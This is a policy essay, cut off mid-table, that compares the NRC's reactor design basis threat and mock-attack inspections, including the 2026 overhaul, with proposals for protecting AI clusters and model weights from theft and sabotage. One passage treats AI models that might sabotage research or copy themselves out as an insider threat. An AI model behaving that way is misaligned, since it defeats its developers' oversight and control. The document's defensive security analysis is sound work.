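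Both sides complain about the rules of the exercises. Controllers stop the action for time-outs, and some tactics are difficult to imitate safely, such as crawling through an "unattended opening", a narrow passage through the security boundary that nobody watches. The industry complains that attackers get an unfair advantage when controllers have to imagine the crawl. Safety rules and pauses could equally hide a weakness. The NRC accepts that these artificial conditions can distort the result, but considers the exercises the most realistic test short of an actual attack. That is a reasonable argument for running them, but not for treating a single result as precise.

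The public also learns little about what happened. The NRC publishes the number of ineffective exercises but does not describe how the attackers won, and it keeps the force-on-force procedure secret. The NRC says that details of a plant's weaknesses would help real attackers, though secrecy is harder to justify once a weakness has been fixed. Congress receives a fuller account because the law requires the NRC to report each evaluation to it in both classified and unclassified form.

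Outsiders find it harder to judge how close the winners came to losing. Lyman wrote in 2010 that a plant that barely won got the same grade as one that won easily, although it would have less margin against a stronger attacker. At the time, NRC staff were developing a more detailed grading system. The marginal category identifies plants that lost part of a target set, but an exercise can still count as effective if the guards stop the attackers at the last door.

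### The overhaul of April 2026

In 2025, two months after President Trump's order to the NRC, the Nuclear Energy Institute asked the agency to stop leading mock attacks at operating plants and let licensees run them. King is the NRC's executive director for operations, its most senior staff official. In *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program*, King (2026) asked the commissioners in February to keep NRC-led attacks but change how they worked.

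King proposed that the NRC lead two exercises in one visit every three years and stop making a separate visit to watch a plant's own exercise. He argued that a single attack might finish quickly, involve only a few guards or test only one route. A second attack would also give inspectors another chance if something disrupted the first, as the weather did in 2025. Some companies considered the proposal a step backward because it would increase NRC oversight.

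King also proposed letting plants write the scenarios. The NRC would choose the target sets, the attack routes and the elements of the DBT to test. The plant would turn these into a detailed attack plan for the NRC to approve, but a plant could still ask the NRC to write the scenario. He expected nearly every plant to write its own. The Department of Energy offers a precedent. Its testers choose from a catalog of scenarios written at each site and approved by a federal official there. The NRC's staff acknowledged that the comparison is imperfect, since those are government facilities.

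King also wanted to drop the words "effective" and "ineffective". Losing an exercise would no longer be a violation in itself, but the plant would still have to correct the weaknesses it exposed. He said the labels had led both sides to care too much about winning and to argue over the planning. He also noted the objection that people might think the NRC was holding plants less accountable.

Two further changes did not need the commissioners' approval. The staff planned to stop acting out some tactics that are hard to simulate, including the use of unattended openings, and to check for the related weaknesses in other inspections. They also planned to adopt a scoring system, written by the industry and reviewed by the NRC, that would limit how many elements of the DBT a scenario could combine. This should prevent scenarios that include every possible difficulty. But a plant tested against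 only some of the DBT attacker's abilities at once has not shown that it can defeat an attacker who uses all of them.

The NRC dates the commissioners' vote to April 3, 2026, though their secretary had signed the order the day before. Safford (2026), in *Staff Requirements*, records what they decided:

- The NRC will run one exercise per inspection instead of the two that King wanted.
- It will still inspect an exercise run by the plant, but should look for ways to use fewer inspectors and more technology.
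- Plants may take a larger part in writing scenarios, and the grading will focus on learning and correcting weaknesses.
- After the current three-year cycle, the NRC will change to observing a single exercise run by the plant.

The current cycle runs from 2026 to 2028, so the last change should begin in 2029. *Nuclear Energy Regulators Roll Back Security Drill Requirements* (Frazin, 2026) gives the date as 2028, which is when the staff must give the commissioners a plan for the transition. The NRC (2026) issued a new force-on-force procedure on June 5, 2026, and most of the wider inspection changes were due to take effect on July 1.

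King's paper put the existing force-on-force inspection at 393 hours of inspectors' time. With one exercise, the new version would have taken about 112 hours if the plant wrote the scenario and 176 if the NRC did. Across all security inspections, the proposal would have cut a plant's yearly average from 287 hours to between 149 and 170.

Cybersecurity accounted for two-thirds of the findings at power plants in 2025. Cybersecurity inspections will now take place every three years instead of every two, which reduces their yearly average from 35 hours to 21. King argued that plants have complied better since the first rounds of inspections, but warned that the NRC might be slower to find problems that plants missed.

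The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) presents the changes as the result of 25 years of experience and a way to concentrate on the most important security work. Jeremy Groom, acting director of the agency's reactor office, told Nuclear News that plant staff know their buildings better than the NRC does and could make the scenarios more realistic. He said the NRC would still choose the target and would never hand over all control.

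Groom is probably right that plant staff know more about their buildings. But they also have a reason not to write a scenario that exposes a weakness that would be expensive to fix, and an NRC reviewer may not notice what they left out. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), Lyman compares the future exercises to professional wrestling and argues that the conflict of interest violates the 2005 law. He also notes that the commissioners chose an option the NRC's staff had never offered them.

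The law is less clear than Lyman suggests. It requires the NRC to conduct evaluations that include mock attacks, but does not expressly say the NRC must run the attacks itself, and it gives the commissioners discretion over conflicts of interest. But the NRC's staff paper helps his case. It lists three safeguards against such conflicts: an independent mock adversary force, standard laser equipment and scenarios written by the NRC. The NRC uses none of these when it observes a plant's own exercise. Unless the transition plan replaces them, the new system will have none of the protections the agency has relied on to meet the law.

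The plants earned their good record since 2004 in mock attacks that the NRC designed and led, so the record does not show that the NRC can safely step back. Comparing how often guards lose in NRC-led and plant-run exercises would be a better test. The order directs the staff to draw lessons from both kinds of exercise before the change, but the NRC is also dropping the grades that would have made the comparison simple.

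## The case for a government-named adversary for AI clusters

Most companies decide for themselves which intruders to defend against and how much to spend on security. Advocates of stronger AI security argue that this arrangement fails at frontier compute facilities, because a theft would also harm people outside the company and the company doesn't know enough about the likely thieves. These arguments support a DBT, although few of the advocates have one in mind.

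### Why firms might protect too little

A developer already has good reason to guard weights that are expensive to produce, but other people may lose more than the developer does from a theft. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could remove a model's safeguards and distribute it widely, and that a rival state could erase years of another country's technological advantage. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights, gives the example of a foreign government that plants a backdoor in a model for use in wartime. The backdoor would not affect the developer's profits until the war began.

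To illustrate how this distorts spending, suppose a theft would cost the developer $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion, and a $300 million security program would cut the chance of a theft by ten percentage points. The program would save the developer an average of $100 million, less than its price, so the developer would turn it down even though it would save the country as a whole an average of $1 billion.

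A developer that paid for stronger security anyway would have to compete with others that did not. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study of security regulation by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), notes that former employees of AI labs have described a lax approach to security, driven by a fear of slowing down. A common rule would remove the disadvantage of spending first, at least among American firms. It would not bind Chinese developers, and Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that strict rules could give them an advantage, but a successful theft would also give them one.

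Published commitments suggest that the incentives are weak. Nevo found that Google DeepMind planned only modest protection even for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. That protection would stop opportunistic professionals but not crime syndicates or insiders. OpenAI's framework committed it to no specific security measures for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Both documents date from early 2025, so they are better evidence of what firms promise voluntarily than of how well they protect their models now.

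The case against intervention is that these firms have money, expertise and a reputation to protect, and that several have voluntarily published security frameworks. Mitch and colleagues add that there is little precedent for a security failure at an AI company harming society, whereas regulators of power grids and health records had years of incidents to cite. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), nobody had publicly documented a confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025.

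That record is only mildly reassuring, because a victim may not notice the copying, or may notice and keep quiet. IAPS reports that OpenAI did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone, without links to a foreign government. OpenAI may have been right, but it made that judgment without the intelligence a government could have provided.

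### What a government could add

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI developers do not have governments' access to classified threat intelligence. Developers can study the intrusions they detect, but they are least likely to detect those by the most capable foreign intelligence services. A firm that designs its defenses around known incidents will therefore tend to prepare for weaker attackers.

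People who spoke to Mitch and colleagues complained that the information the government shared was sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that too many agencies wanted to be the point of contact. Security clearances let a few employees see classified material, but they must read it in secure rooms and cannot pass it on to most of their colleagues. A DBT avoids part of this problem because it gives the conclusion without the evidence. An engineer can prepare for a team of attackers with certain skills and a certain amount of time without learning how the government found out about them.

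Industry can also imagine a strong attacker without official help. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an operation comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. The document is a draft for a nonprofit task force, and its contributors include security executives from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA). But the task force has no authority to make anyone prepare for that attacker, and it cannot check its description against current classified intelligence unless a government helps.

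The remaining argument is about how to judge whether a site is secure enough. Mitch and colleagues found that the security frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft drew on a patchwork of sources, including NIST controls, a standard from the accounting profession, NSA guidance and RAND's work. They also give an example of a rule a regulator might write: "Prevent sophisticated nation-state actors from gaining unauthorized access" to model weights, stealing them or tampering with them.

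A designer cannot tell from that sentence how long the intruders will keep trying or whether they have bribed an administrator. Two inspectors could reach opposite verdicts on the same building. If the operator then challenged a fine in court, each side's expert could assume a different attacker and be correct under that assumption. If the government specified the attacker, the designer, the inspector and the judge could all assess whether the site would stop that attacker. The judge might need access to protected details, which would complicate the case, but the question would be answerable.

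A shared DBT is useful only if it is kept up to date. Mitch and colleagues cite a review of the federal security program for chemical plants, which found that the Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance in more than a decade. If a DBT went that long without revision, every AI cluster could comply with it and still be unsafe.

### Who proposes what

Mitch and colleagues studied how governments and industries get private firms to adopt security standards. They compared American regimes for nuclear power, chemicals, the electric grid, health records, payment cards, cloud services and defense contractors. They interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025. Few of them currently worked at AI labs, and several federal experts were reluctant to talk during a change of administration. They could not determine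 which regime works best because little public data exists on how secure the regulated firms are.

The case is more convincing on what goes wrong when no outsider checks an organization's security. When the health department began auditing organizations that had mostly assessed themselves, it found that many lacked basic protection for electronic records. A 2019 audit of defense contractors, which had vouched for their own compliance, found some without multifactor authentication. These controls are well known, and a firm that fails to install them is unlikely to have prepared for a foreign intelligence service.

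The study groups nuclear power with chemicals as industries where a security failure could be catastrophic for outsiders and the owner therefore has too little reason to prevent it. It draws mostly on the licensing, inspection and enforcement around the nuclear DBT. A reactor owner needs a license to operate, which the NRC can suspend or revoke. The agency also focuses its inspections on plants with repeated or serious problems and publishes its enforcement actions. AI developers need no such license, so a regulator would need another source of leverage.

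In the study's government-enforced model, SAFE-AI, that leverage comes from a new act of Congress. The regulator would sort developers by the computing power used to train their models. Those above 10²⁶ arithmetic operations would have to write a security plan against nation-state threats, submit to regular audits, and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Government specialists would also try to break into their systems. Fines for critical violations would start at $10 million and could rise by $5 million a day, and the regulator could halt training until the developer fixed the problem.

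SAFE-AI comes close to a DBT, but it includes no government statement of what the nation-state attacker can do. Its targets correspond roughly to the third and fourth of RAND's five security levels, so they do not cover top-priority operations by the most capable states. Mitch and colleagues rate it highest for security and worst for the burden on industry. They do not recommend it outright, and say the choice depends on how dangerous policymakers think AI will become.

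Nevo wants the government to build the means of defense before deciding whether to require them. The White House would coordinate a two-to-three-year effort on hardware, software, staff, buildings and security operations. The effort would include small prototype data centers, then full-scale ones costing tens of billions of dollars, which the government would own and run with private partners. Intelligence agencies would report regularly on threats to AI systems. Every quarter, the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would attack strategically important AI systems using physical intrusion, deception, insiders' credentials and "zero-days" (software flaws unknown to their maker).

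That proposal includes a threat assessment and realistic test attacks, but it does not define, publicly or in protected form, an attacker that operators must be able to defeat. The testers would effectively choose the adversary each time, so an operator could fail a quarterly test against a method nobody had asked it to prepare for. Such a result is useful for finding weaknesses but is a poor basis for a penalty. Nevo mentions the NRC only as a precedent for screening employees.

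*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) goes furthest in comparing AI labs to nuclear sites. Arnold, a political scientist, was responding to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to make developers disclose their safety evaluations. He argues that disclosure cannot stop spies and that advanced labs are "more like private nuclear facilities" than ordinary businesses. He would leave low-risk models unregulated. For the riskiest, he would require government-audited data centers, federal vetting and clearances for staff, and a classification system that treats models and the methods of building them as state secrets.

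Arnold names China as the main adversary, and also Russia, but does not say what attacker capabilities a site should be prepared for. Naming a country doesn't specify those capabilities, because the same intelligence service might send a phishing email to one target and spend years placing an agent in another. Much of his evidence that labs are vulnerable comes from an April 2025 report by Gladstone AI, a consultancy, which described attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyze a data center.

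*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies tell the government how they protect training runs and weights, with stricter requirements as models improve. It says companies may need help from intelligence agencies to defend against a state. A DBT would instead start with the government telling companies which adversaries to expect.

| | Who describes the attacker | Duty on operators | Who runs mock attacks |
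|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor DBT | The regulator | Condition of the license | The regulator, until plants take over |
| SAFE-AI, in Mitch and colleagues | Nobody in detail | Law, with tiers set by training compute | Government specialists |
| Nevo | Intelligence agencies, without a fixed standard | None at first | Government agencies, quarterly |
| Arnold | Nobody in detail | Rules for riskier models | None; government audits |
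| Thiergart and colleagues | A private task force | None | The operator tests itself |

None of these proposals is a DBT. SAFE-AI would need the least change to become one, because it already has binding outcomes, security plans and government tests. Adding a description of the attacker would clarify what those outcomes mean.

### A specimen threat statement

The text below illustrates what such a description might look like. No government has adopted it. It follows the pattern of 10 CFR 73.1, with one statement for theft and one for sabotage, and leaves the numbers to a protected document.

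*(1) Theft of model weights.* The operator must stop the following attackers from taking a usable copy of a protected model out of the facility:

- Remote intruders who are patient and well funded, write their own tools, know of undiscovered software flaws, steal staff credentials, and can enter through any connected network, including those of tenants and administrators.
- Insiders, including employees, contractors, tenants' staff and visiting technicians, who give information, take part in the theft or act alone.
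- Supply-chain tampering, in which someone alters hardware, firmware or software before delivery or during repair to create a hidden way in or out.
- Armed or covert entry by a group that uses force, stealth or deception to carry off storage devices or attach equipment to the machines.
- Drones that carry equipment for intercepting signals from the building, or drop it nearby.
- Any combination of these in one coordinated operation.

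*(2) Sabotage.* The operator must stop the following attackers from secretly altering a protected model or training run, or from putting the facility out of service for more than 30 days:

- Remote intruders with the abilities in (1), who change training data, checkpoints or weights, or take over the controls for power and cooling.
- Insiders, as in (1).
- Supply-chain tampering, in which someone plants corrupted training data or parts that fail on command.
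- Armed entry by attackers with military training, automatic weapons and explosives, who are willing to die and may bring a vehicle bomb.
- Drones, alone or in groups, that carry explosives to transformers, generators or cooling equipment.
- Any combination of these in one coordinated operation.

The protected document would give the number of intruders and corrupt insiders, the time and money available to them, and the size of the explosive charges. The 30-day figure is invented, and a real one would depend on who relies on the cluster and how long they could manage without it.

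Most of the specimen's entries draw on nine categories of attack, ranging from password cracking to bribery, that Nevo reproduces from RAND's 2024 report. The specimen includes explosive drones because of the strikes on Amazon's data centers in March 2026. It leaves out missiles, large military drones and the RAND list's "military takeover" because a private company could not reasonably defeat them. The specimen describes the cyber intruder's skills, patience and purpose, where the NRC's text has only "A cyber attack", because an AI cluster's weights are more likely to be stolen over the network than by armed attackers.

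A government would still have to check that some real adversary could do all of this at once. Probably only a state could, and whether a private operator should have to defeat a state is a separate dispute.

Incidents with AI agents in 2026 raise the question of whether the models running at a site should count as insiders. Thiergart and colleagues describe models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out as "a distinct form of insider threat", though their first draft contains no measures specific to such models. A speaker in the FAR.AI talk *Security* warns that these systems could act more autonomously than anything insider programs have dealt with. Background checks and interviews don't help with models, but restrictions on what leaves the building apply to both models and people.

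### From a named thief to a data limit

A theft DBT would affect those restrictions more directly than any other part of the design. Copying a 2-terabyte model takes about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second and about 18.5 days at 10 megabits per second.

A thief would need less than five hours to copy the data over the faster connection and more than 16 days over the slower one. If the security team needs two days to notice the traffic, work out what it is and cut the connection, it would act far too late in the first case and with more than two weeks to spare in the second. A limit on outgoing data can therefore delay a thief until the team responds, as walls and heavy doors do at a reactor.

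Thiergart and colleagues propose building the limit into hardware, so that even an intruder who controlled every computer inside could not raise it. The weights would sit in an isolated part of the network, and anything too large for its outgoing connection would have to travel on encrypted storage devices. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that Anthropic already uses limits of this kind.

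*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains the appeal of limiting how much data can leave a data center. If only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes. The defender does not have to predict how a thief would operate, but the limit must cover every exit, including the separate network that administrators use, which IAPS lists as one of the routes for stealing weights.

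The correct limit depends on how long the attacker can go unnoticed, which a DBT could specify. The next table shows the fastest connection that would keep a thief from completing a 2-terabyte copy in the time given, even if the thief used its full capacity. The last column shows how many 500-word answers the same connection could carry, at 3,000 bytes each and ignoring overhead.

| Time the DBT attacker stays undetected | Fastest safe connection (megabits per second) | Answers per second |
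|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 26 | 1,100 |
| 30 days | 6.2 | 260 |
| 90 days | 2.1 | 86 |
| 1 year | 0.5 | 21 |

IAPS notes that Chinese state hackers have stayed hidden in important American networks for months or even years. A DBT based on attackers this hard to detect would push the operator toward the bottom row of the table, and 21 answers a second is very little for a public service. The operator could compress the answers, since ordinary language shrinks much more than model weights do, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* points out. It could also pay to detect the thief sooner, which would move it up the table. Without a named attacker, the operator cannot know which row applies.

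The figures are for a thief who needs all 2 terabytes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that such limits are less effective if weights can be compressed significantly, so a designer should allow for a smaller file.

Tight limits also interfere with normal work. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the limits might make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites, which some companies have built their networks to do. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a stricter design for sites that run finished models, using links that physically carry data in only one direction. Because these sites would have fixed software and limited connectivity, the report recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use.

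### Where the comparison with walls fails

A data limit slows customers as well as thieves, so operators will always be under pressure to relax it. A reactor's walls, by contrast, obstruct attackers but hardly affect the customers who use the electricity.

The limit also does not stop a thief from carrying the storage devices out of the building, so the specimen still includes armed and covert entry. The limit offers little protection against sabotage, because a saboteur needs to get commands or corrupted data into the site and may not need to send anything out.

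It fails most completely with know-how. The speaker in *Security* points out that an important algorithmic secret can be a couple of lines of code. At half a megabit per second, the slowest speed in the table, 300 bytes of code would leave in about five thousandths of a second. An employee can also memorize the lines and explain them to a new employer. A search would find nothing, and the employee might not think of it as theft.

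A fuel facility subject to the NRC's theft DBT can keep the material it must protect, such as plutonium, inside one boundary. An AI company cannot confine its ideas this way because people can carry them out in memory. A government could write a third threat statement for know-how, but the defenses would be mostly rules about who may learn what. If the theft statement applied only to weights, operators could design defenses to meet it and inspectors could test them, but a rival could still catch up by acquiring the company's know-how.

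## The case for security levels, controls or losses instead

A government could regulate AI clusters without writing a threat statement like the specimen. It could adopt the security levels that RAND has published, or a list of controls for AI hardware, which NIST has begun to prepare. It could also identify the losses a site must never suffer and require a design that prevents them, whoever the attacker is.

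### RAND's ladder of attackers and levels

RAND (2024) interviewed more than 30 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies for its report on protecting model weights. It sorted attacks into five operational capacity classes (OC1 to OC5), which combine the attackers' skill, staff, money, infrastructure and existing access into a single scale. Each class includes the capabilities of the one below it. RAND then described five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each of which should stop attacks in the class with the same number.

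| Attacker class | Who is in it | Main additions at the matching level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | SL1: multifactor login, access logs, encryption where practical |
| OC2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort, and capable groups on low-priority jobs | SL2: weights kept only on servers, guarded data centers, outside security reviews |
| OC3 | Major criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: an insider-threat program, approval by several people for sensitive access, two independent layers of defense |
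| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state groups, which can mount more than 100 a year | SL4: limits on outgoing data built into hardware, four independent layers |
| OC5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | SL5: a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

OC5 is the attacker with about 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion that Thiergart and colleagues adopted for their draft standard.

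RAND listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights and asked its experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each would be for each class of attacker. The ratings assumed that the target was an average technology company with only basic protection. RAND generally placed a defense in the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for the method it blocks, then adjusted the lists after further consultation. Eight of the 38 methods scored 1 for the first three classes but higher for OC4 or OC5. A company that prepared only for criminals could reasonably ignore those eight, which would leave them open to a foreign intelligence service.

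The scores apply to a single operation, and RAND points out that many attempts together have a better chance of success. Suppose a site stops 95 percent of OC4 operations and faces ten independent ones in a year. The chance that it stops all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. The site could meet the standard for SL4 and still have about a 40 percent chance of having its weights stolen that year.

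RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but they disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about limits on outgoing data, which some considered extremely useful and others considered both ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. A regulator that wrote SL4 or SL5 into law would have to take a side in those disputes.

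The main advantage of security levels is that everyone uses the same scale. General frameworks such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework let each organization set its own requirements, and RAND argues that firms can then reach very different conclusions about what it takes to stop a given attacker. That's a problem when the public shares the losses, though it may be fine when a firm bears them alone. Anyone can read RAND's levels without a clearance. A company can start using them before any legislature has acted, and move up a level as its models become more dangerous.

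### How a level differs from a DBT

A security level, like a DBT, ties the strength of the defense to a described attacker. But the NRC chooses the attacker a reactor owner must defend against, while an AI company chooses its own level and can lower it later. RAND says its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

RAND also publishes the measures it thinks each level needs, whereas the NRC mostly keeps the attacker's details secret and lets the operator design the defense. RAND's levels therefore give an AI company more practical help, but the company could be tempted to treat the list of measures as the goal. RAND itself warns that an overly prescriptive framework can draw attention away from what a particular organization needs.

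RAND's 2024 security levels cover fewer threats than the specimen DBT. They deal only with theft of weights, so a site could reach SL4 without protecting its training data from poisoning or its transformers from explosives. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since added five matching levels for algorithmic know-how, based on 44 ways to steal it. They expect that a company might reasonably protect its weights at the fourth level and its know-how at the second if it thinks spies are more interested in the weights.

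Grading security by level is useful because not every cluster holds a model worth a $1 billion attack by a state. But a DBT system can also be graded, as the NRC's is, so a government could write a DBT with a weaker adversary for smaller clusters.

### The draft standard for SL5

Thiergart and five co-authors have begun to turn SL5, the highest security level, into a standard. They wrote version 0.1, dated March 2026, for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded a year earlier. About 100 people from AI labs, government and data center companies work on the technical side. The task force wants AI labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The first version therefore concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

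The draft is an overlay on NIST Special Publication 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that many high-security organizations already use. Many of the controls have blanks for the organization to fill in. For example, one requires two people to approve certain commands, and the organization specifies which commands. The overlay fills in some of these blanks and adds guidance, so a firm that already follows the catalogue can see what SL5 would change.

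The SL5 network would have no connection to any outside network. Inside it, the weights would sit in "weight enclaves", each confined to one building, where only tested and digitally signed code could run. Programmers could not work interactively there. Experiments that AI models write and run would take place in confined environments elsewhere on the closed network. Traffic between buildings would pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one device would not expose the traffic.

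The task force's requirements for buildings borrow from the rules for rooms where US officials handle intelligence secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous barrier, with no windows unless safety codes require them. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors, so the operator can check each person and nobody can follow another in. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones stay outside. Because a spy can reconstruct data from the radio signals that computers give off, the racks that process protected models would need shielding that weakens those signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power.

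Some of this equipment does not exist yet. The draft calls for accelerators that can keep weights hidden even from the server they are plugged into. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, that protection still depends partly on the server's main processor, and makers of commercial chips do not claim that their chips resist physical attack. Security features have to go into a chip before its design is final, so a lab that waits until it needs them will get them years too late.

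Thiergart and colleagues are least sure that a company can manage staff security alone. They divide jobs into five tiers of sensitivity, with deeper background checks and closer monitoring for more sensitive jobs. Everyone fills in a private version of the form the US government uses for security clearances. But a company can check only sources it may lawfully use, and the draft says adequate vetting against this attacker may require classified contracts, information sharing with the government or new legal authority. Government cooperation could also give labs access to NSA-certified encryption devices and a federal program of trusted chip suppliers.

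Under the draft, the company decides which of its models need SL5 protection, and its security chief certifies the building. The draft lists self-certification as an open question. It would be a serious weakness in a binding standard, given what RAND's study of compliance regimes found when auditors checked organizations that had attested to their own compliance.

### Where the developers stand

RAND's 2024 report says that reaching SL5 is "currently not possible". For the lower levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures that protect know-how, and that firms could probably begin work on the third level now. That is a guess about the industry as a whole, and it concerns know-how rather than weights.

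The evidence for individual companies is mostly promises. The protection Nevo found in Google DeepMind's early 2025 framework corresponds to SL2. Security executives from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft but do not necessarily endorse all of it.

None of this amounts to an audited security level. A company may sincerely believe it has reached SL3, but without an inspector, outsiders can't tell whether RAND's experts would agree.

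### Controls matched to the technology

A catalogue of controls has a practical advantage over a DBT or a ladder of security levels. An engineer can follow it without knowing anything about foreign intelligence services, and an inspector can check most of it on the spot. But the existing catalogues predate AI clusters.

Guo and Tomlinson compare AI data centers with the supercomputers that scientists use for simulations, for which NIST already has a tailored security overlay. They look for differences that create new weaknesses. For example, a shared accelerator that does not clear its memory after a job may let the next customer read data left by the previous one. An operator can see the need to clear the memory without any intelligence about likely attackers.

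Other weaknesses are harder to fix. A customer can send a model huge numbers of ordinary questions and train a cheaper imitation on the answers. Guo and Tomlinson suggest logging the questions and answers to detect this. They also recommend continuously checking every user, device and program, including those already inside the network. They would have hardware verify software before it runs and require a person to approve critical actions such as releasing a new model.

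SP 800-239, the draft by Guo and Tomlinson, analyzes threats and gaps and makes some basic recommendations. It should lead to guidelines. NIST took comments until September 25, 2026. The draft leaves staff, the supply chain and the building to a separate NIST effort, so an operator that followed every recommendation would still need another document for rules on who may enter the computer hall.

The Foundation for American Innovation examined where the assumptions behind the most widely used security standards fail at a site that one company owns and uses to train frontier models. Many standards place inspection at the boundary, on the assumption that the main danger lies in traffic entering or leaving. In a training cluster, enormous amounts of data move between accelerators inside the boundary, where there are often no inspection points, and common monitoring tools may be too slow to keep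 up. An operator that notices something suspicious must decide whether to stop the run and lose expensive computing time.

The foundation also points out that each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model. It proposes starting from NIST's strictest standard set of controls and writing an overlay for AI, as Thiergart and colleagues have done for SL5. In the meantime, it tells operators to guard checkpoint storage as tightly as their most privileged systems, isolate the network that administrators use, and prepare specific plans for stolen weights or poisoned training data.

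These are sensible recommendations, and a government could require several of them now. But someone still has to decide how much of each control is enough, and that depends on the attacker. The foundation assumes that capable states and sophisticated insiders will attack, and it criticizes existing standards for recommending too little protection against radio leakage. That criticism makes sense only if attackers might bring antennas near the site. The same standards would be adequate for a site that only had to keep out amateurs.

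The blanks in NIST's catalogue raise the same difficulty. To fill in which commands need two people's approval, an operator needs some idea of who might misuse them. If the government doesn't describe the attacker to plan for, each operator will have to assume one itself.

### Starting from losses

*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) starts with goals and losses and considers particular threats later. It adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method for finding the conditions under which a whole system could cause a loss, including those in which every part works as intended.

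Comer and Young described the steps in an AI data center's work, removed every step and feature they could do without, and defined what the people and machines in charge must and must not do. Then they repeated the process. Their short presentation does not list the losses they started from, but the reasoning might run like this for theft of weights:

| Unacceptable loss | System state that would allow it | Rule for the design |
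|---|---|---|
| An outsider obtains a usable copy of the model | A readable copy sits on a device that can leave the building | Weights are readable only inside chips that stay in the building |
| The same | An outgoing link can carry the whole model before anyone reacts | No outgoing link is fast enough |
| The same | One person can reach both the encrypted file and its key | No single person can reach both |

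The table does not specify attackers, so the same three rules would apply to a bribed employee, a criminal gang or a misbehaving AI agent. The method's strength is that the designer does not have to predict who will attack or how. The limits on outgoing data discussed in the previous section work the same way.

Comer and Young arrived at a very unusual data center, which they compare to a factory. It would tolerate delays, run only intermittently, and have no network connection. Its software would be fixed, and its equipment would be custom-built for one purpose. Few people would work there, and few physical items would enter. Comer and Young contrast this design with "general purpose + controls", the practice of adding security measures to an ordinary data center, which they conclude has "limited upside".

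That conclusion is plausible. A building with no network connection doesn't need a better firewall, and its operator can stop worrying about a large family of attacks. But the public evidence consists of praise from an unnamed executive and six slides, which include no test against an attacker and no cost estimate. Comer and Young also report that their approach let executives agree on a strategy in two days instead of two months, but this is better evidence of quick agreement than of security.

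The design would suit an agency that sends in a batch of documents and can wait for the analysis, but not a chatbot with millions of users or researchers who change their code every day. A company could keep its most dangerous model in such a building and run its other models elsewhere, but it would still need to secure those.

Comer and Young also assume an attacker, describing their task as securing an AI data center against loss from a "Nation-State Threat Actor". They need one because a designer cannot work out from the list of losses alone how thick the walls should be or how many of the remaining staff might be working for someone else.

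The NRC's system partly resembles this approach. Both of its DBTs begin with a loss, and operators work out their target sets from that loss. They consider the attacker when they test whether the defense can prevent it.

### One bribed technician

Suppose a foreign intelligence service bribes a hardware supplier's technician, who regularly repairs servers at an AI site, to take a drive that holds model weights and leave a small device attached to the administrators' network. This is plausible, since RAND lists bribery among the ways to obtain weights, and the people consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues considered human spying highly feasible for all five classes of attacker when the target is know-how.

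At SL2, the operator would log the technician's visit and encrypt the weights, so the drive might be useless without the keys. But RAND does not count insiders as part of the threat at SL2, and the planted device could go unnoticed. At SL3, the operator would regularly search the premises for such devices and run an insider-threat program. At SL4, it would ban devices near the weights and occasionally test employees' integrity. At SL5, it would supervise everyone who enters.

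Under the supervision Thiergart and colleagues describe, only people in the top tier, whom they call custodians, may enter the protected area unescorted, and two authorized people must be present at all times. A custodian would have to stay with the technician throughout the visit, and someone would log everything the technician did. The accelerators would also resist tampering, and might erase their secrets if he tried to open them.

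The control approach would focus on the machines. Under Guo and Tomlinson's controls, the planted device would have to prove its identity before it could communicate, and the servers would refuse altered firmware. Guidance from the Foundation for American Innovation would add a separate, closely guarded network for administrators. These measures could stop the technician even if nobody suspected him, but neither document specifies how many colleagues might be helping him.

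Comer and Young would try to avoid the technician's visit. He would seldom enter if a failed server could stay switched off until the next scheduled repair. If old drives never left the building intact, he would also have nothing useful to carry out.

Under the specimen DBT, the operator would have to show that it could stop this insider, together with as many others as the protected document specified.

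| Approach | What the operator would do about the technician | What stays undecided |
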